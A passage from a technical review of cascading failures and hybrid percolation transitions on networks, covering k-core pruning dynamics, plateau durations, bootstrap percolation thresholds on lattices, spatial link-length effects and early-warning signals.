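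Lee, Choi and colleagues followed such collapses in networks of 5.12 million nodes, where N^(2/3) is about 30,000. They counted nodes that were marginal from the start separately from nodes that became marginal during the avalanche. For a long time, almost all the removed nodes had been marginal from the start, and the branching ratio stayed close to 1. Then removals of newly marginal nodes rose quickly and pushed the ratio well above 1.

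### How far the mechanism is shared

Lee, Choi and colleagues found the same two phases in three other models: an epidemic in which a first contact may weaken a person without infecting them, Watts's threshold model with a threshold of 16 per cent, and interdependent networks. In interdependent networks, a node is marginal if only one link of either kind still connects it to the giant component. These findings are good evidence for a common mechanism because the simulations tracked each step of the collapse as well as its result. The evidence covers cascades on random networks in which earlier losses weaken the remaining nodes.

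Matching exponents are weaker evidence, because any cascade on a tree-like network will have β = 1/2, γ_a = 1/2 and τ = 3/2 if its condition for survival is a smooth curve touching the diagonal. Interdependent networks and k-cores both meet this condition, so their agreement mainly confirms that the tree calculation works. *Critical behavior of cascading failures in overloaded networks* (Perez, Ben Porath and colleagues, 2023) reports exponents similar to those of interdependent networks for breakdowns in which failed links overload others. This extends the agreement to another kind of model, but it could have the same explanation.

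Models that share exponents can still jump under different conditions. Cho and Kahng (2026), in *Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions*, note that interdependent networks keep their hybrid transition in scale-free networks with γ below 3, whereas the k-core shrinks continuously there. For interdependent square lattices, which are not tree-like, they quote β = 0.53 ± 0.02 and τ = 1.59 ± 0.02, which are close to the values for random networks but not clearly equal to them.

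Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid universality classes of systemic cascades*, propose a broader explanation that also covers lattices if failures can act over long distances. They treat the jump as a spinodal, the point at which a metastable state disappears, as when superheated water can no longer remain liquid. They divide cascades with β = 1/2 into two classes according to whether exchanging the two states of every element leaves the rules unchanged, as it does in a magnet without an external field. Core pruning belongs to the class without this symmetry.

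The preprint of that work, *Hybrid spinodals for long-range cascades*, gives separate predictions for the two classes. Without the symmetry, the average threshold of a finite system should approach its final value as N^(−2/3), and the largest finite avalanche should have order N^(2/3). With the symmetry, the exponents should be −1/2 and 3/4. Simulations of interdependent lattices in two to eight dimensions and of a core-pruning model with random long-range links agreed with the first pair. In a model magnet, the exponents switched between the two pairs when the researchers changed the form of its feedback. These predictions test the theory more severely than β = 1/2 does because they differ between the classes.

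The simulations also confirmed that thresholds vary between systems by an amount of order N^(−1/2), more than the N^(−2/3) from the cascade itself. For a million nodes, these are about 0.001 and 0.0001. Bonamassa and colleagues conclude that random noise hides the critical fluctuations, and they advise caution with size exponents obtained by making curves coincide. This caution applies to the values of ν_m near 2 in the table, which may reflect only the noise. The variation between systems may also explain why Lee and colleagues found that the threshold approaches its final value as about N^(−1/2) for the 3-core but as N^(−2/3) for interdependent networks.

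Cluster-merging models jump by a different mechanism. In one example from the review by Cho and Kahng, a network starts without links. Each new link joins a random node to a node from the smallest clusters, which together hold about a fraction g of all nodes. This rule slows the growth of large clusters until one suddenly expands to include most of the network. There are no thresholds, marginal nodes or avalanches of removals, and the critical behaviour appears in the sizes of the clusters that remain after the jump. As g rises from 0 to 1, the exponent of the cluster-size distribution rises from 2 to 2.5 and β from 0 to 0.5.

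Cho and Kahng therefore place these models in a separate category, but list scaling relations that both categories satisfy. One is again γ = 1 − β, where γ now describes the average cluster. It holds because each new link adds, on average, one finite cluster to the largest one. The same counting argument works for avalanches and applies whatever causes the jump, so the shared relation cannot show that the causes are alike.

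The standard exponents do not hold for all cascades. In *Universality and scaling laws in the cascading failure model with healing*, Stippinger and Kertész (2017) find them in interdependent networks only when healing is below a critical strength. Above it, the jump disappears and fluctuations follow the central limit theorem. One-way influence can also change the −3/2 law. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) considers a chain of groups in which events in one group can trigger events in the next, but not the reverse. If two such groups each have a branching ratio of exactly 1, the standard branching calculation gives a total size distribution that falls as s^(−5/4) for cascades starting in the upstream group, so very large cascades are more common than in a single group.

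## How a collapse unfolds over time

An Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 3.25 has no 3-core, so pruning with k = 3 removes all of it. The first round removes 37 per cent of the nodes. The thirteenth removes only 1.4 per cent of the original number, and with nearly a quarter of the nodes still in place, the pruning seems to be coming to a stop. Then the losses grow again. In a network of 100 million nodes, pruning removes the last nodes in about the twenty-eighth round.

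### The pruning equations

Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2015), in *Critical dynamics of the k-core pruning process*, follow the number of links that nodes have left. Let P(d, t) be the share of all nodes with d links after t rounds, and c_t the mean degree at that time, with removed nodes counted as nodes without links. A random remaining link leads to a node that the next round removes with probability

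w_t = (1/c_t) Σ_{d<k} d P(d, t)

A node with k or more links stays for this round but loses each of its links with probability w_t, independently of the others because the network is tree-like. For d above zero, the share of nodes with d links after the next round is therefore

P(d, t + 1) = Σ_{d′ ≥ max(d, k)} P(d′, t) C(d′, d) (1 − w_t)^d w_t^(d′−d)

With k = 3 and a mean degree of 3.25, w is 0.165 in the first round. A node with four links has a 49 per cent chance of keeping all of them and a 38 per cent chance of keeping three. In the remaining 13 per cent of cases it falls below three, and the second round removes it.

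For an Erdős–Rényi network, the recursion from the k-core calculation is enough. In terms of x_t, the average number of supporters in round t, it starts from x_1 = c and continues with

x_{t+1} = c · P(Poisson(x_t) ≥ k − 1)

and the share of nodes left after t rounds is P(Poisson(x_t) ≥ k). Jiang, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2013), in *Parallel Peeling Algorithms*, tested the corresponding formula on networks of a million nodes in which each link joins four nodes at once. In one case it predicted that 93,245 nodes would be left after ten rounds, and the average over 1,000 simulations was 93,398.

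### Above, at and below the threshold

The table follows two networks whose mean degrees lie about 0.1 below and above the 3-core threshold of 3.351.

| Round | Removed, mean degree 3.25 | Left, mean degree 3.25 | Removed, mean degree 3.45 | Left, mean degree 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 51.0% | 10.1% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 44.3% | 5.1% | 51.7% |
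| 5 | 3.2% | 36.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 30.2% | 0.7% | 43.6% |
| 13 | 1.4% | 22.7% | 0.2% | 42.0% |
| 18 | 1.7% | 15.0% | 0.05% | 41.6% |
| 22 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 0.02% | 41.5% |
| 26 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 41.5% |

Above the threshold, the losses eventually shrink by a constant factor per round, here 0.78, so the network approaches its core exponentially. Below the threshold, the losses start large, then drop to a plateau of small losses before the network collapses completely.

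Exactly at the threshold, the losses keep shrinking, but ever more slowly. Baxter and colleagues derived that the loss in round t falls as 1/t², and their numerical solution for k = 3 gave an exponent of 1.993. The coefficient for k = 3 is about 1.2, so the hundredth round removes roughly 0.01 per cent of all nodes, with roughly 1 per cent still to be removed.

Complete collapse can take fewer rounds than settling. With 100 million nodes, the network in the table that keeps its core takes about 60 rounds to lose its last node outside the core, twice as many as the other network takes to disappear. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each process ends. In a settling network, each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining surplus, so the number of rounds is proportional to log N. In a collapsing network, x becomes small and each round roughly squares it, so the final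 stage takes only about log log N rounds.

Baxter and colleagues solved their equations for k = 3 and k = 5 and simulated pruning on networks of 100 million nodes. For k = 3, one simulated network collapsed at a mean degree of 3.3511 and another kept its core at 3.35111, a difference of about 500 links. Both values are slightly above the threshold for an infinite network, 3.35092, but by no more than the usual variation between networks of this size. The researchers compared the simulations with theoretical curves chosen to have about the same total duration, so the close match confirms the shape of the process, including the long plateau, more than the predicted duration at a given mean degree.

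### Why the plateau lasts so long

In the two-curve picture of the k-core, x moves in each round by the vertical gap between the S-shaped curve and the diagonal. Just below the threshold the curves nearly touch, and x has to pass through a narrow gap in very small steps. Let Δ be the distance of the mean degree from the threshold and u the distance of x from the touching point. For k = 3, expanding the curve around that point gives

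change in u per round ≈ −(0.5352Δ + 0.2212u²)

The first term is the width of the gap at its narrowest, and the second describes how it widens on either side. Adding up the time spent at each u gives the total duration:

T ≈ π / √(0.5352 × 0.2212 × Δ) ≈ 9.13/√Δ

Baxter and colleagues found 9.133/√Δ from the full equations. Above the threshold, the first term changes sign, and u stops changing where the two terms cancel. Near that point, the distance to it shrinks by a factor of e every τ rounds, with τ ≈ 1.45/√Δ.

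| Distance from threshold Δ | Rounds to collapse T, k = 3 | T, k = 5 | Settling time τ, k = 3 | τ, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 27 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 84 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 267 | 46 | 42 |

Baxter and colleagues explain these laws with a one-variable model of a particle sliding through a viscous liquid down a slope with one nearly flat stretch. With suitable units and direction, its speed is δ + u², where δ measures how far the slope is from having a truly flat point. If δ is positive, the particle passes the stretch in a time π/√δ. If δ is negative, the slope has a dip, and the particle settles there with τ = 1/(2√|δ|). At equal distances on either side of the critical point, the ratio of the two times is 2π, or 6.283. The pruning equations gave 6.29 for k = 3 and 6.28 for k = 5, even though the coefficients themselves differ by 8 per cent between the two values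 of k.

Mathematicians have proved most of this scaling. *The stripping process can be slow* (Gao and Molloy, 2015) shows that the number of rounds is of order log N/√Δ above the threshold and at least of order 1/√Δ below it. A sequel with the same title (Gao, 2015) adds an upper bound below the threshold that exceeds the lower bound by little more than a factor of log(1/Δ). It also proves that the losses per round first fall and then rise. These results require Δ to be somewhat larger than 1/√N. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues also fit the inverse square root law. With 2.56 million nodes and a threshold of 0.772 links per node, collapse took an average of 13.0 rounds at 0.70 links per node and 23.8 at 0.75. The ratio of these times is 1.83, and the law predicts 1.80.

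Real changes rarely come in rounds. Iwata and Sasa (2008), in *Dynamics of k-core percolation in a random graph*, let each node come up for checking at random times, on average once per unit of time. For k = 3, x then follows

dx/dt = c · P(Poisson(x) ≥ 2) − x

The right-hand side is the same gap as before, so the plateau remains and its length still scales as 1/√Δ. Activation also has a plateau. For a mean degree of 5 and r = 3, the same expansion gives its length as about 2.97/√(f − 0.1366) rounds, which is 26 rounds when 15 per cent of nodes are seeds and 51 when 14 per cent are.

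### The branching ratio during the plateau

During the plateau, few nodes lose two links in the same round, so the branching ratio B from the analysis of avalanches keeps its form on a network that is still losing nodes:

b_t = k(k − 1)P(k, t)/c_t

Pruning removes marginal nodes but also creates new ones, and near the threshold the net effect is that b_t slowly increases. Below the threshold, b_t is slightly less than 1 at the start of the plateau, so each round removes slightly fewer nodes than the last. Near the midpoint, b_t reaches 1, rounds remove the fewest nodes, and a giant cluster of marginal nodes forms. After that, each round removes more nodes than the last, and pruning removes the giant cluster and finally the whole network.

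The change in b_t is very gradual. In the one-variable model with Δ = 0.001 and k = 3, b_t is about 0.98 a quarter of the way through, 1 at the midpoint and 1.02 after three quarters. At the threshold, Baxter and colleagues find that b_t ≈ 1 − 2/t, so it approaches 1 without reaching it. Multiplying these factors over successive rounds produces the 1/t² decline. Above the threshold, b_t levels off below 1 and no giant marginal cluster forms.

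Other systems follow the same course. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems*, simulated activation with r = 6 on a million nodes with mean degree 10. When links could span the whole system, the branching ratio stayed near 1 during a plateau, and then most of the network activated between rounds 68 and 74. They attribute the end of the plateau to a chance fluctuation that lifts the ratio above 1. In the pruning equations, the accumulated damage raises the ratio without any fluctuation. Chance affects the outcome only in a finite network very close to its threshold.

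*The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* reports laboratory measurements (2024) on coupled superconducting networks, in which a long plateau precedes the jump. The estimated branching ratio was 1 along the plateau at the critical current. At higher currents it was below 1, and the cascade stopped early. At lower currents it was above 1, and the networks became superconducting.

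### Small losses do not show that a network is safe

The number of nodes lost in a single round can be a misleading guide to whether a network will collapse. In the table of rounds, the network with mean degree 3.45 lost 2.0 per cent of all nodes in its fifth round and kept a large core, while the one with mean degree 3.25 lost only 1.4 per cent in its thirteenth round and still disappeared.

Closer to the threshold, the losses are even more misleading. For k = 3, the round with the smallest loss removes a fraction of about 0.14Δ of all nodes, which is 0.014 per cent at Δ = 0.001. Over the middle half of that collapse, about 145 rounds, the network loses only 2.6 per cent of its original nodes. About 27 per cent remain at the midpoint, and pruning eventually removes all of them.

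The trend in the losses is more informative than their size, but it takes time to show. A quarter of the way through the collapse at Δ = 0.001, each round removes about 0.978 times as many nodes as the one before. In a network equally far above the threshold, the factor at the same round is about 0.967. Even with 100 million nodes, chance changes this factor by about 0.005 from round to round, so it takes several rounds to tell the two networks apart. By the midpoint the difference is clear, because the losses have stopped shrinking in the collapsing network but are still shrinking in the other.

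### When an intervention has the most effect

Suppose that something briefly pushes the particle back by a small distance s. It has to cover that distance again at its current speed, so the collapse comes later by s/(δ + u²). The delay is largest where the particle moves most slowly, at the midpoint. Solving for u as a function of time gives

delay = (s/δ) · sin²(πt/T)

Baxter and colleagues give an approximate curve that agrees with this only near the midpoint. A tenth of the way through, their curve puts the effect at 39 per cent of its maximum, whereas the exact solution gives 10 per cent. In both, the maximum grows as 1/δ, so the same small push gains ten times as much time when the system is ten times closer to the threshold.

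The recursion for pruning behaves similarly. At a mean degree of 3.25, adding 0.05 to the average number of supporters in round 4 delays the collapse by 0.3 rounds. The same addition delays it by 0.9 rounds if made in round 12 and by 0.4 rounds if made in round 21.

However, a brief push only postpones the collapse. Preventing it requires a lasting change strong enough to create a dip in the slope ahead of the particle. The table compares the two kinds of intervention in the one-variable model.

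| Time of intervention, as a share of T | Delay from a brief push, relative to the maximum | Lasting push needed to prevent collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | just over δ |
| 0.25 | 50% | just over δ |
| 0.50 | 100% | just over δ |
| 0.75 | 50% | 2δ |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10δ |

To prevent the collapse, a lasting push that begins by the midpoint needs only to exceed the system's distance from the threshold. After the midpoint, the strength needed rises quickly. A weaker push still delays the collapse, and the delay is longer if the push begins earlier. A small push that begins at the midpoint delays the collapse half as long as one that begins at once, and one that begins three quarters of the way through delays it 9 per cent as long.

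The advice to wait for the midpoint therefore applies only to brief interventions. Even then it is hard to follow, because the midpoint is the round with the smallest losses, and an observer can recognise it only once losses have begun to rise. Baxter and colleagues also worked out the response for the particle, not for a network. In a network, an intervention would have to restore links or exempt particular nodes from the rule, and the choice of nodes would matter.

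### How long it takes in a finite network

In an infinite network, T grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, but in a finite network random fluctuations end the plateau. At the threshold, round t removes about N/t² nodes, and each removal causes on average one more. When m such chains of removals run in parallel, random fluctuations typically take about m rounds to make them die out or grow in number. These fluctuations therefore dominate once N/t² has fallen to about t, after roughly N^(1/3) rounds. Iwata and Sasa obtain the same exponent by adding random noise to the equation for u.

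Lee, Choi and colleagues found this duration for single avalanches at the threshold. In their two-step epidemic model, the time before the sudden spread grew with network size N as N^0.35. Lee, Cho and Kahng (2016), in *Diverse types of percolation transitions*, relate the law to ordinary random networks. At their own threshold, these networks have a largest component of about N^(2/3) nodes, with a length of about N^(1/3) links.

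Lee, Choi and colleagues call these N^(1/3) rounds a "golden time" for preventing a large cascade, because until then the avalanche has affected only about N^(2/3) nodes. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 rounds and 1 per cent of the nodes in a network of a million nodes, and 1,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent in a network of a billion. But most avalanches at the threshold stop by themselves. By the s^(−3/2) law, only about one in N^(1/3) grows to N^(2/3) nodes, so stopping every avalanche early in the smaller network would take about a hundred interventions for each collapse prevented. The golden time applies to an avalanche in an existing core, not to pruning that starts from the full network, where the first few rounds remove half the nodes.

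The exponent 1/3 describes a network at its own threshold. At the average threshold, a typical network is about 1/√N from its own threshold, so the law for T gives a duration of order N^(1/4). The proofs do not settle whether this is correct, because for mean degrees this close to the threshold, Gao and Molloy's lower bound is close to N^(1/4) and Gao's upper bound is close to N^(3/4).

The time of collapse is also hard to predict because individual thresholds differ. For k = 3, the threshold has a standard deviation of 1.75/√N, which the law for T converts to a standard deviation of about 8/(Δ^(3/2)√N) rounds. The collapse takes about 91 ± 8 rounds at Δ = 0.01 in a network of a million nodes, and 289 ± 25 rounds at Δ = 0.001 in a network of 100 million.

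Iwata and Sasa predict a weaker effect, with the variance of the collapse time growing as Δ^(−5/2) instead of Δ^(−3). Their simplified equation includes the noise during the plateau but omits the random differences that build up before it, which should dominate near the threshold. They note that whether this simplification is justified is an open question.

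## Networks in which links are local

On a random network in which every node has four neighbours, activation with r = 2 spreads to the whole network once seeds exceed one ninth of the nodes. Just below that share, only about a third of the nodes end up active. Every node of a square lattice also has four neighbours, yet an infinite square lattice fills from any positive share of seeds. On the lattice, active nodes can form a compact block that keeps growing at its edges, which cannot happen on a tree-like network.

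### How an active rectangle grows

Suppose that all nodes in a rectangle are active. Each node just outside it has one active neighbour and needs one more. A single seed in the adjacent row fills that row along the whole side, because the seed's neighbours activate first, then their neighbours, and so on. Growth can also cross a row without seeds if the next row contains one, because the node between that seed and the rectangle has two active neighbours. That node activates, and both rows fill. Growth in one direction stops only at two successive rows without a seed.

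With 5 per cent seeds, the probability that two successive rows are both empty is 66 per cent for rows of four nodes, 13 per cent for rows of 20 and 0.004 per cent for rows of 100. Small rectangles therefore usually get stuck, but one much longer than 1/f is almost certain to keep growing. Such a rectangle is a nucleus, or critical droplet, like a water droplet large enough to grow in damp air.

The risk of getting stuck falls exponentially with the rectangle's length, so the risks at all later stages have a finite sum. Each starting point therefore has a tiny but positive chance of growing forever. An infinite lattice has infinitely many starting points, so growth succeeds somewhere and covers the whole lattice. Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Bootstrap percolation is local*, credit van Enter with this result and Schonmann with its extension to d dimensions. Any positive share of seeds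 fills the infinite d-dimensional lattice if r is at most d, and no share below 100 per cent does if r is larger. For example, on the square lattice with r = 3, four inactive nodes that form a 2 × 2 square each have at most two active neighbours, so they stay inactive.

For pruning, the result with r = 2 means that any amount of random damage destroys the whole 3-core of an infinite square lattice.

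### The critical seed share in a finite lattice

A lattice of L by L nodes has only L² starting points, so the seeds must be dense enough for at least one of them to succeed. To estimate how dense, consider a square that grows from one corner by adding rows and columns. A row of m nodes contains a seed with probability u ≈ 1 − e^(−fm). If every new row and column needed a seed, the probability of unlimited growth would be the product of u² over all m. With z = fm, this is approximately

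exp[−(2/f) ∫₀^∞ −ln(1 − e^(−z)) dz] = exp[−π²/(3f)]

since the integral equals π²/6. But growth can cross single empty rows. The probability that a series of rows contains no two successive empty ones shrinks with each additional row by the factor

β = [u + √(u(4 − 3u))]/2

which is larger than u. Replacing u by β reduces the integral to π²/18, exactly a third of its previous value, so a starting point succeeds with probability of about exp[−π²/(9f)]. Among L² starting points, one success is likely when L² exp[−π²/(9f)] is about 1, or

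f_c ≈ π²/(18 ln L) ≈ 0.548/ln L

Halving the critical share therefore requires squaring the side of the lattice.

In 1988 Aizenman and Lebowitz proved that the critical share lies between two constants divided by ln L. Holroyd replaced both constants with π²/18 in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation* (2002). As L grows and f shrinks, the probability that the lattice fills tends to 1 if f ln L stays above π²/18 and to 0 if it stays below.

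The growing square shows only that seeds above the threshold are enough. The harder part of the proof was showing that no other route, such as several rectangles growing separately and then merging, is much more likely. Hartarsky and Teixeira later showed that allowing only one rectangle to grow, without such mergers, delays activation by a factor that is small compared with the total time. *Sharp metastability transition for two-dimensional bootstrap percolation with symmetric isotropic threshold rules* (Duminil-Copin and Hartarsky, 2023) extends the sharp threshold to lattices in which each node has a larger, convex and symmetric neighbourhood.

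In higher dimensions, the critical share can fall even more slowly. On the cubic lattice with r = 3, it is proportional to 1/ln ln L. Koval and Peres (2026), in *The tower transition in majority bootstrap percolation*, consider r = d when the number of dimensions d is large. For the critical share to fall to 25 per cent, the side of the lattice must be about as large as a tower of 2d/3 twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits.

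### Why simulations gave the wrong constant

Before Holroyd's proof, Adler, Stauffer and Aharony estimated the constant from simulations of lattices with sides up to 28,800. They obtained 0.245 ± 0.015, less than half the correct value of 0.548. For a modified rule, under which a node needs an active neighbour in its row and another in its column, they estimated 0.47, while the correct value is 1.645.

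The simulated lattices were far too small to show the limiting behaviour. According to Hartarsky and Teixeira, the side L at which a lattice with seed share f fills satisfies

ln L = 0.548/f − 7.05/√f + smaller terms

The second term becomes negligible as f approaches zero, but very slowly. It is as large as the first at f = 0.006 and 1.6 times as large at about f = 0.016, the smallest value that had been simulated. The second term therefore exceeds the first throughout the simulated range, and even using both terms does not give a useful approximation there.

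The second term is negative because a rectangle has many ways to grow. Gravner and Holroyd (2007), in *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, show that the two sides of a growing rectangle can differ by about 1/√f. Each way of growing with unequal sides is less likely than growth as a near-perfect square, but there are so many of them that together they make success more likely. *Clarification of the Bootstrap Percolation Paradox* also found that calculations became credibly comparable with simulations once they included rectangles with slightly unequal sides.

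The error was hard to see in the simulations because the transition at each lattice size was sharp. The range of f ln L over which filling goes from unlikely to likely shrinks roughly as 1/ln L, but the distance from the limit shrinks only as 1/√(ln L). Repeated runs therefore agreed closely even though they were all far from the limit, and the uncertainty of ±0.015 did not include this distance. Halving the distance requires raising L to the fourth power, which from L = 28,800 would mean a lattice with a side of about 7 × 10¹⁷ if this scaling already held there. For the modified rule, Gravner and Holroyd prove that f ln L is still at least 1 per cent below its limit when L = 10³⁰⁰⁰.

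Extrapolation was unreliable even when the correct limit was known. Gravner and Holroyd quote a fit, with the limit fixed at π²/18, in which the distance from the limit shrinks as (ln L)^(−0.2). *A sharper threshold for bootstrap percolation in two dimensions* (2010) proves that the exponent is −0.5, apart from slower logarithmic factors.

Hartarsky and Teixeira obtained accurate numbers by following a single growing rectangle instead of simulating a whole lattice. Their program stores the rectangle's side lengths and which of the rows around it are known to be empty, and calculates the probability of every possible next step. In 24 hours on one graphics card, it reached seed shares about 2,000 times smaller than simulations had reached. The table gives results for a related rule, under which a node activates when the other three corners of a unit square are active. For this rule, the limit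 of f ln L is π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Seed share f | Approximate side L at which the lattice fills | f ln L | Percentage of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 10³¹ | 1.11 | 68% |
| 1/1,024 | 10⁶⁶⁰ | 1.48 | 90% |
| 1/16,384 | 10¹¹⁴⁰⁰ | 1.60 | 97% |
| 1/131,072 | 10⁹²⁷⁰⁰ | 1.63 | 99% |

Even with these data, fitting both terms and their exponents simultaneously gave 4.25 for the second constant instead of 5.80, though the first was accurate to within 0.4 per cent.

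The limiting constant is misleading for any lattice that could exist. At L = 28,800 it gives a critical share of 5.3 per cent, while the simulated constant gives 2.4 per cent, which is much closer to the true value at that size. The simulations described the lattices they covered reasonably well and were misleading only about much larger ones. An extrapolation can therefore fit all the data and still be wrong by a factor of two if rare events in larger systems set the threshold.

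### Whether the hybrid transition survives in space

The theory of the hybrid transition assumes a tree-like network, so it does not settle whether a three-dimensional lattice can have one. *Fate of the Hybrid Transition of Bootstrap Percolation in Physical Dimension* (Rizzo, 2018) argues that it cannot. Rizzo takes M copies of a lattice, called layers, and reconnects the copies of each link at random between them. Every node keeps its number of neighbours, but a path that closed a short loop now usually ends in a different layer. With infinitely many layers, the network is tree-like and has the hybrid transition. With a finite number, loops add corrections in powers of 1/M.

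Near the transition, the most important corrections at every order match those of an equation with a random term. Without constants and the influence of neighbouring places, the equation reads

m² = σ + h

where σ is the distance from the threshold, m is the distance of the local outcome from its value at the jump, and h is a random quantity that differs from place to place. If h is zero, m = √σ, which is the square-root law of the hybrid transition. But wherever h is below −σ, the equation has no real solution. Some places are therefore already past their own threshold while the system as a whole is not, and a collapse can begin there.

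Rizzo concludes that below eight dimensions, the hybrid transition disappears as soon as loops have any effect. At best, fluctuations grow at first, as they would near a hybrid transition, and then an ordinary first-order jump occurs. He calls this an avoided transition and suggests that the 4-core of the four-dimensional lattice may be an example. An earlier calculation starting from infinitely many dimensions had suggested that the hybrid transition survives. Rizzo's argument covers lattices near the tree-like case and cannot exclude unrelated kinds of transition on particular lattices.

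Simulations in two dimensions support his conclusion. *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (Shi, Li and Deng, 2026) uses triangular lattices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 nodes, in which each node can link to any node within a distance R. Each node has 6 possible neighbours for R = 1, 126 for R = 6 and 14,844 for R = 64. Each possible link is present with the same probability, and pruning then reduces the network to its k-core. As R grows without limit, the network becomes an Erdős–Rényi network.

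| k | Range R | Transition | Mean degree at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | continuous | 3.59 |
| 4 | 4 | continuous | 5.31 |
| 6 | 4 | continuous | 8.93 |
| 6 | 6 | first-order | about 9.55 |
| 6 | unlimited | hybrid | 8.37 |

The continuous transitions have the same exponents as ordinary percolation in two dimensions. In the first-order cases, a lattice near the transition either keeps a large core or loses it entirely. Averaging over all lattices blurs this jump, so the researchers also took an average over only the lattices that kept a core. The size of these cores changed smoothly up to the jump and did not follow the square-root law. As R increases, first-order jumps appear at lower values of k, and for large R they probably occur at every k from 3 upwards.

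Shi and colleagues found no hybrid transition at any finite range, although in some cases they could not tell a continuous transition from a first-order one. For k = 3 and R = 64, the transition looked hybrid on smaller lattices, but less so as the lattices grew. They suggest that this effect of lattice size explains why a 2024 study by Leyang Xue and others reported a hybrid transition at large but finite ranges.

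In the first-order cases, the mean degree needed to keep a core rises with the lattice size L, and its distance from the final value shrinks as 1/ln L. Collapse begins at a rare void, where so few nodes survive that pruning spreads outwards. Larger lattices are more likely to contain such a void, so they need a higher mean degree to keep a core. This is the pruning version of growth from a nucleus. The value of 9.55 in the table is less certain than its quoted error of 0.02 suggests, because Shi and colleagues obtained it by extrapolating in 1/ln L from lattices whose transitions were still far from that value.

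### How link length changes the transition

Link length also determines the kind of transition when activation spreads from seeds. Zhang and colleagues placed one million nodes on a 1,000 by 1,000 square grid whose opposite sides are joined. They then added five million links, giving every network a mean degree of 10. They drew each link's length l at random with probability proportional to e^(−l/ζ), where ζ sets the typical length. Every node except the seeds needed six active neighbours to become active.

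| Typical link length ζ | Transition to large-scale activation | How activity spreads | Duration at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | continuous | many local clusters grow and gradually join | not compared |
| 6 and 12 | first-order | a nucleus expands through the network | proportional to L |
| 1,000, the side of the grid | hybrid | branching over the whole network | proportional to L^(2/3) |

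With ζ = 3, each round activates fewer nodes than the one before, and no cluster can keep growing by itself. With ζ = 12, one cluster reaches the critical size after about 50 rounds and then expands in all directions at a constant speed, so the time it takes to cross the network is proportional to L. Because longer links carry the front further in each round, the speed is proportional to ζ and the crossing time to 1/ζ.

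With ζ = 1,000, activity spreads without a front and the network behaves like a random one. The measured threshold was 24.213 per cent seeds, close to the 24.208 per cent given by the seed equation, and the active share followed the square-root law before the jump. Since N = L², a duration proportional to L^(2/3) is also proportional to N^(1/3), as in critical cascades on random networks.

In all these networks, as in random ones, a giant active component appears at a lower seed share than large-scale activation does. That share falls steadily as links become longer, but the threshold for large-scale activation is lowest at ζ = 6. Shorter links keep clusters too isolated to support one another, while longer links spread each cluster's connections over so many distant nodes that few of them have enough active neighbors to activate.

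At ζ = 1,000, the typical link length equals the side of the grid, so the hybrid transition there does not contradict Rizzo's results or those for k-cores. These results suggest that the jump would become first-order if ζ stayed at 1,000 while the grid became many times larger. *Bootstrap percolation on spatial networks* (2014) gives similar evidence for r = 3 on lattices with additional long links. If the probability of a link of length l is proportional to l^α, a hybrid transition occurs only for α above about −1, where most of the additional links are comparable in length to the whole lattice.

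### When a small group succeeds where random seeds fail

Because activation grows from a nucleus, the arrangement of the seeds can matter more than their number. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let activation spread from random seeds until it stopped, then activated every node within a circle and let it spread again. They varied the seed share, the link length and the circle's radius on a 500-by-500 grid of nodes, and found three phases. In one, random seeds alone activate the whole network. In another, activation does not spread even from a circle nearly as wide as the grid. Between them is a metastable phase, in which random seeds alone do not activate the whole network, but adding a circle above a critical radius does.

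The circle must have a minimum size because a small circle curves too sharply for nodes at its edge to have enough neighbours inside it. Suppose that each node has ten neighbours spread evenly over a disc of radius ζ, and that 20 per cent of the nodes outside the circle are active. Far from the circle, a node has at least six active neighbours with probability 0.6 per cent. At the edge of a very large circle, half of a node's neighbours lie inside, which raises the probability to 63 per cent. If the circle's radius is only ζ/2, a quarter of the neighbours lie inside, and the probability is 17 per cent.

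Zhang and colleagues also require gaps of inactive nodes to be smaller than the ring of nodes that the circle can activate. Larger gaps would cut the active interior off from the nodes outside and stop the front. Their theory reproduces and explains the three phases but does not fully predict them, because it uses gap sizes measured in simulations.

In the metastable phase, the critical radius at a given seed share and link length did not increase with grid size, so a fixed number of neighbouring nodes can activate a network of any size. The boundary between this phase and the one in which no circle spreads is abrupt and became sharper on larger grids. A slight increase in seed share or a small change in link length can thus make a network vulnerable to a local group, and Zhang and colleagues see no reliable warning before this happens.

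They also conclude that arbitrarily large networks can remain stable under random seeding in the metastable phase. This cannot be strictly true if a fully active circle of fixed size is enough, because random seeding will produce one by chance somewhere in a sufficiently large network. However, that network may have to be far larger than any real one. A circle with a radius of 10 contains about 314 nodes, and with 20 per cent seeds, the probability that all of them are seeds is about 10^(−220). Less perfect clusters can also grow, so the true probability is higher, but it may still be negligible in a network of a million nodes. In practice, a network can therefore be safe from scattered seeds but vulnerable to a few hundred seeds in one place.

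## Warning signals before a jump

As a random network approaches its jump, each additional seed activates more nodes, and the network takes longer to settle afterwards. Most warning signals measure one of these two effects. Some require a map of the network and the thresholds of its nodes, while others need only repeated measurements of one quantity, such as the temperature in a beehive. There are good theoretical reasons to expect such signals on random networks, but field tests are rare. In a controlled comparison of beehives, the standard time-series signals did not distinguish collapsing colonies from healthy ones.

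### The response to additional seeds

Amplification is the number of additional active nodes per additional seed, counting the seed itself. Between successive rows of the earlier table for c = 5 and r = 3, from 5 per cent seeds to the critical 13.66 per cent, it takes the values 1.3, 1.8, 3.1, 7.1 and 31. If m is the share of all nodes that are marginal, differentiating the seed equation gives

dS/df = [(1 − S)/(1 − f)] / (1 − cm)

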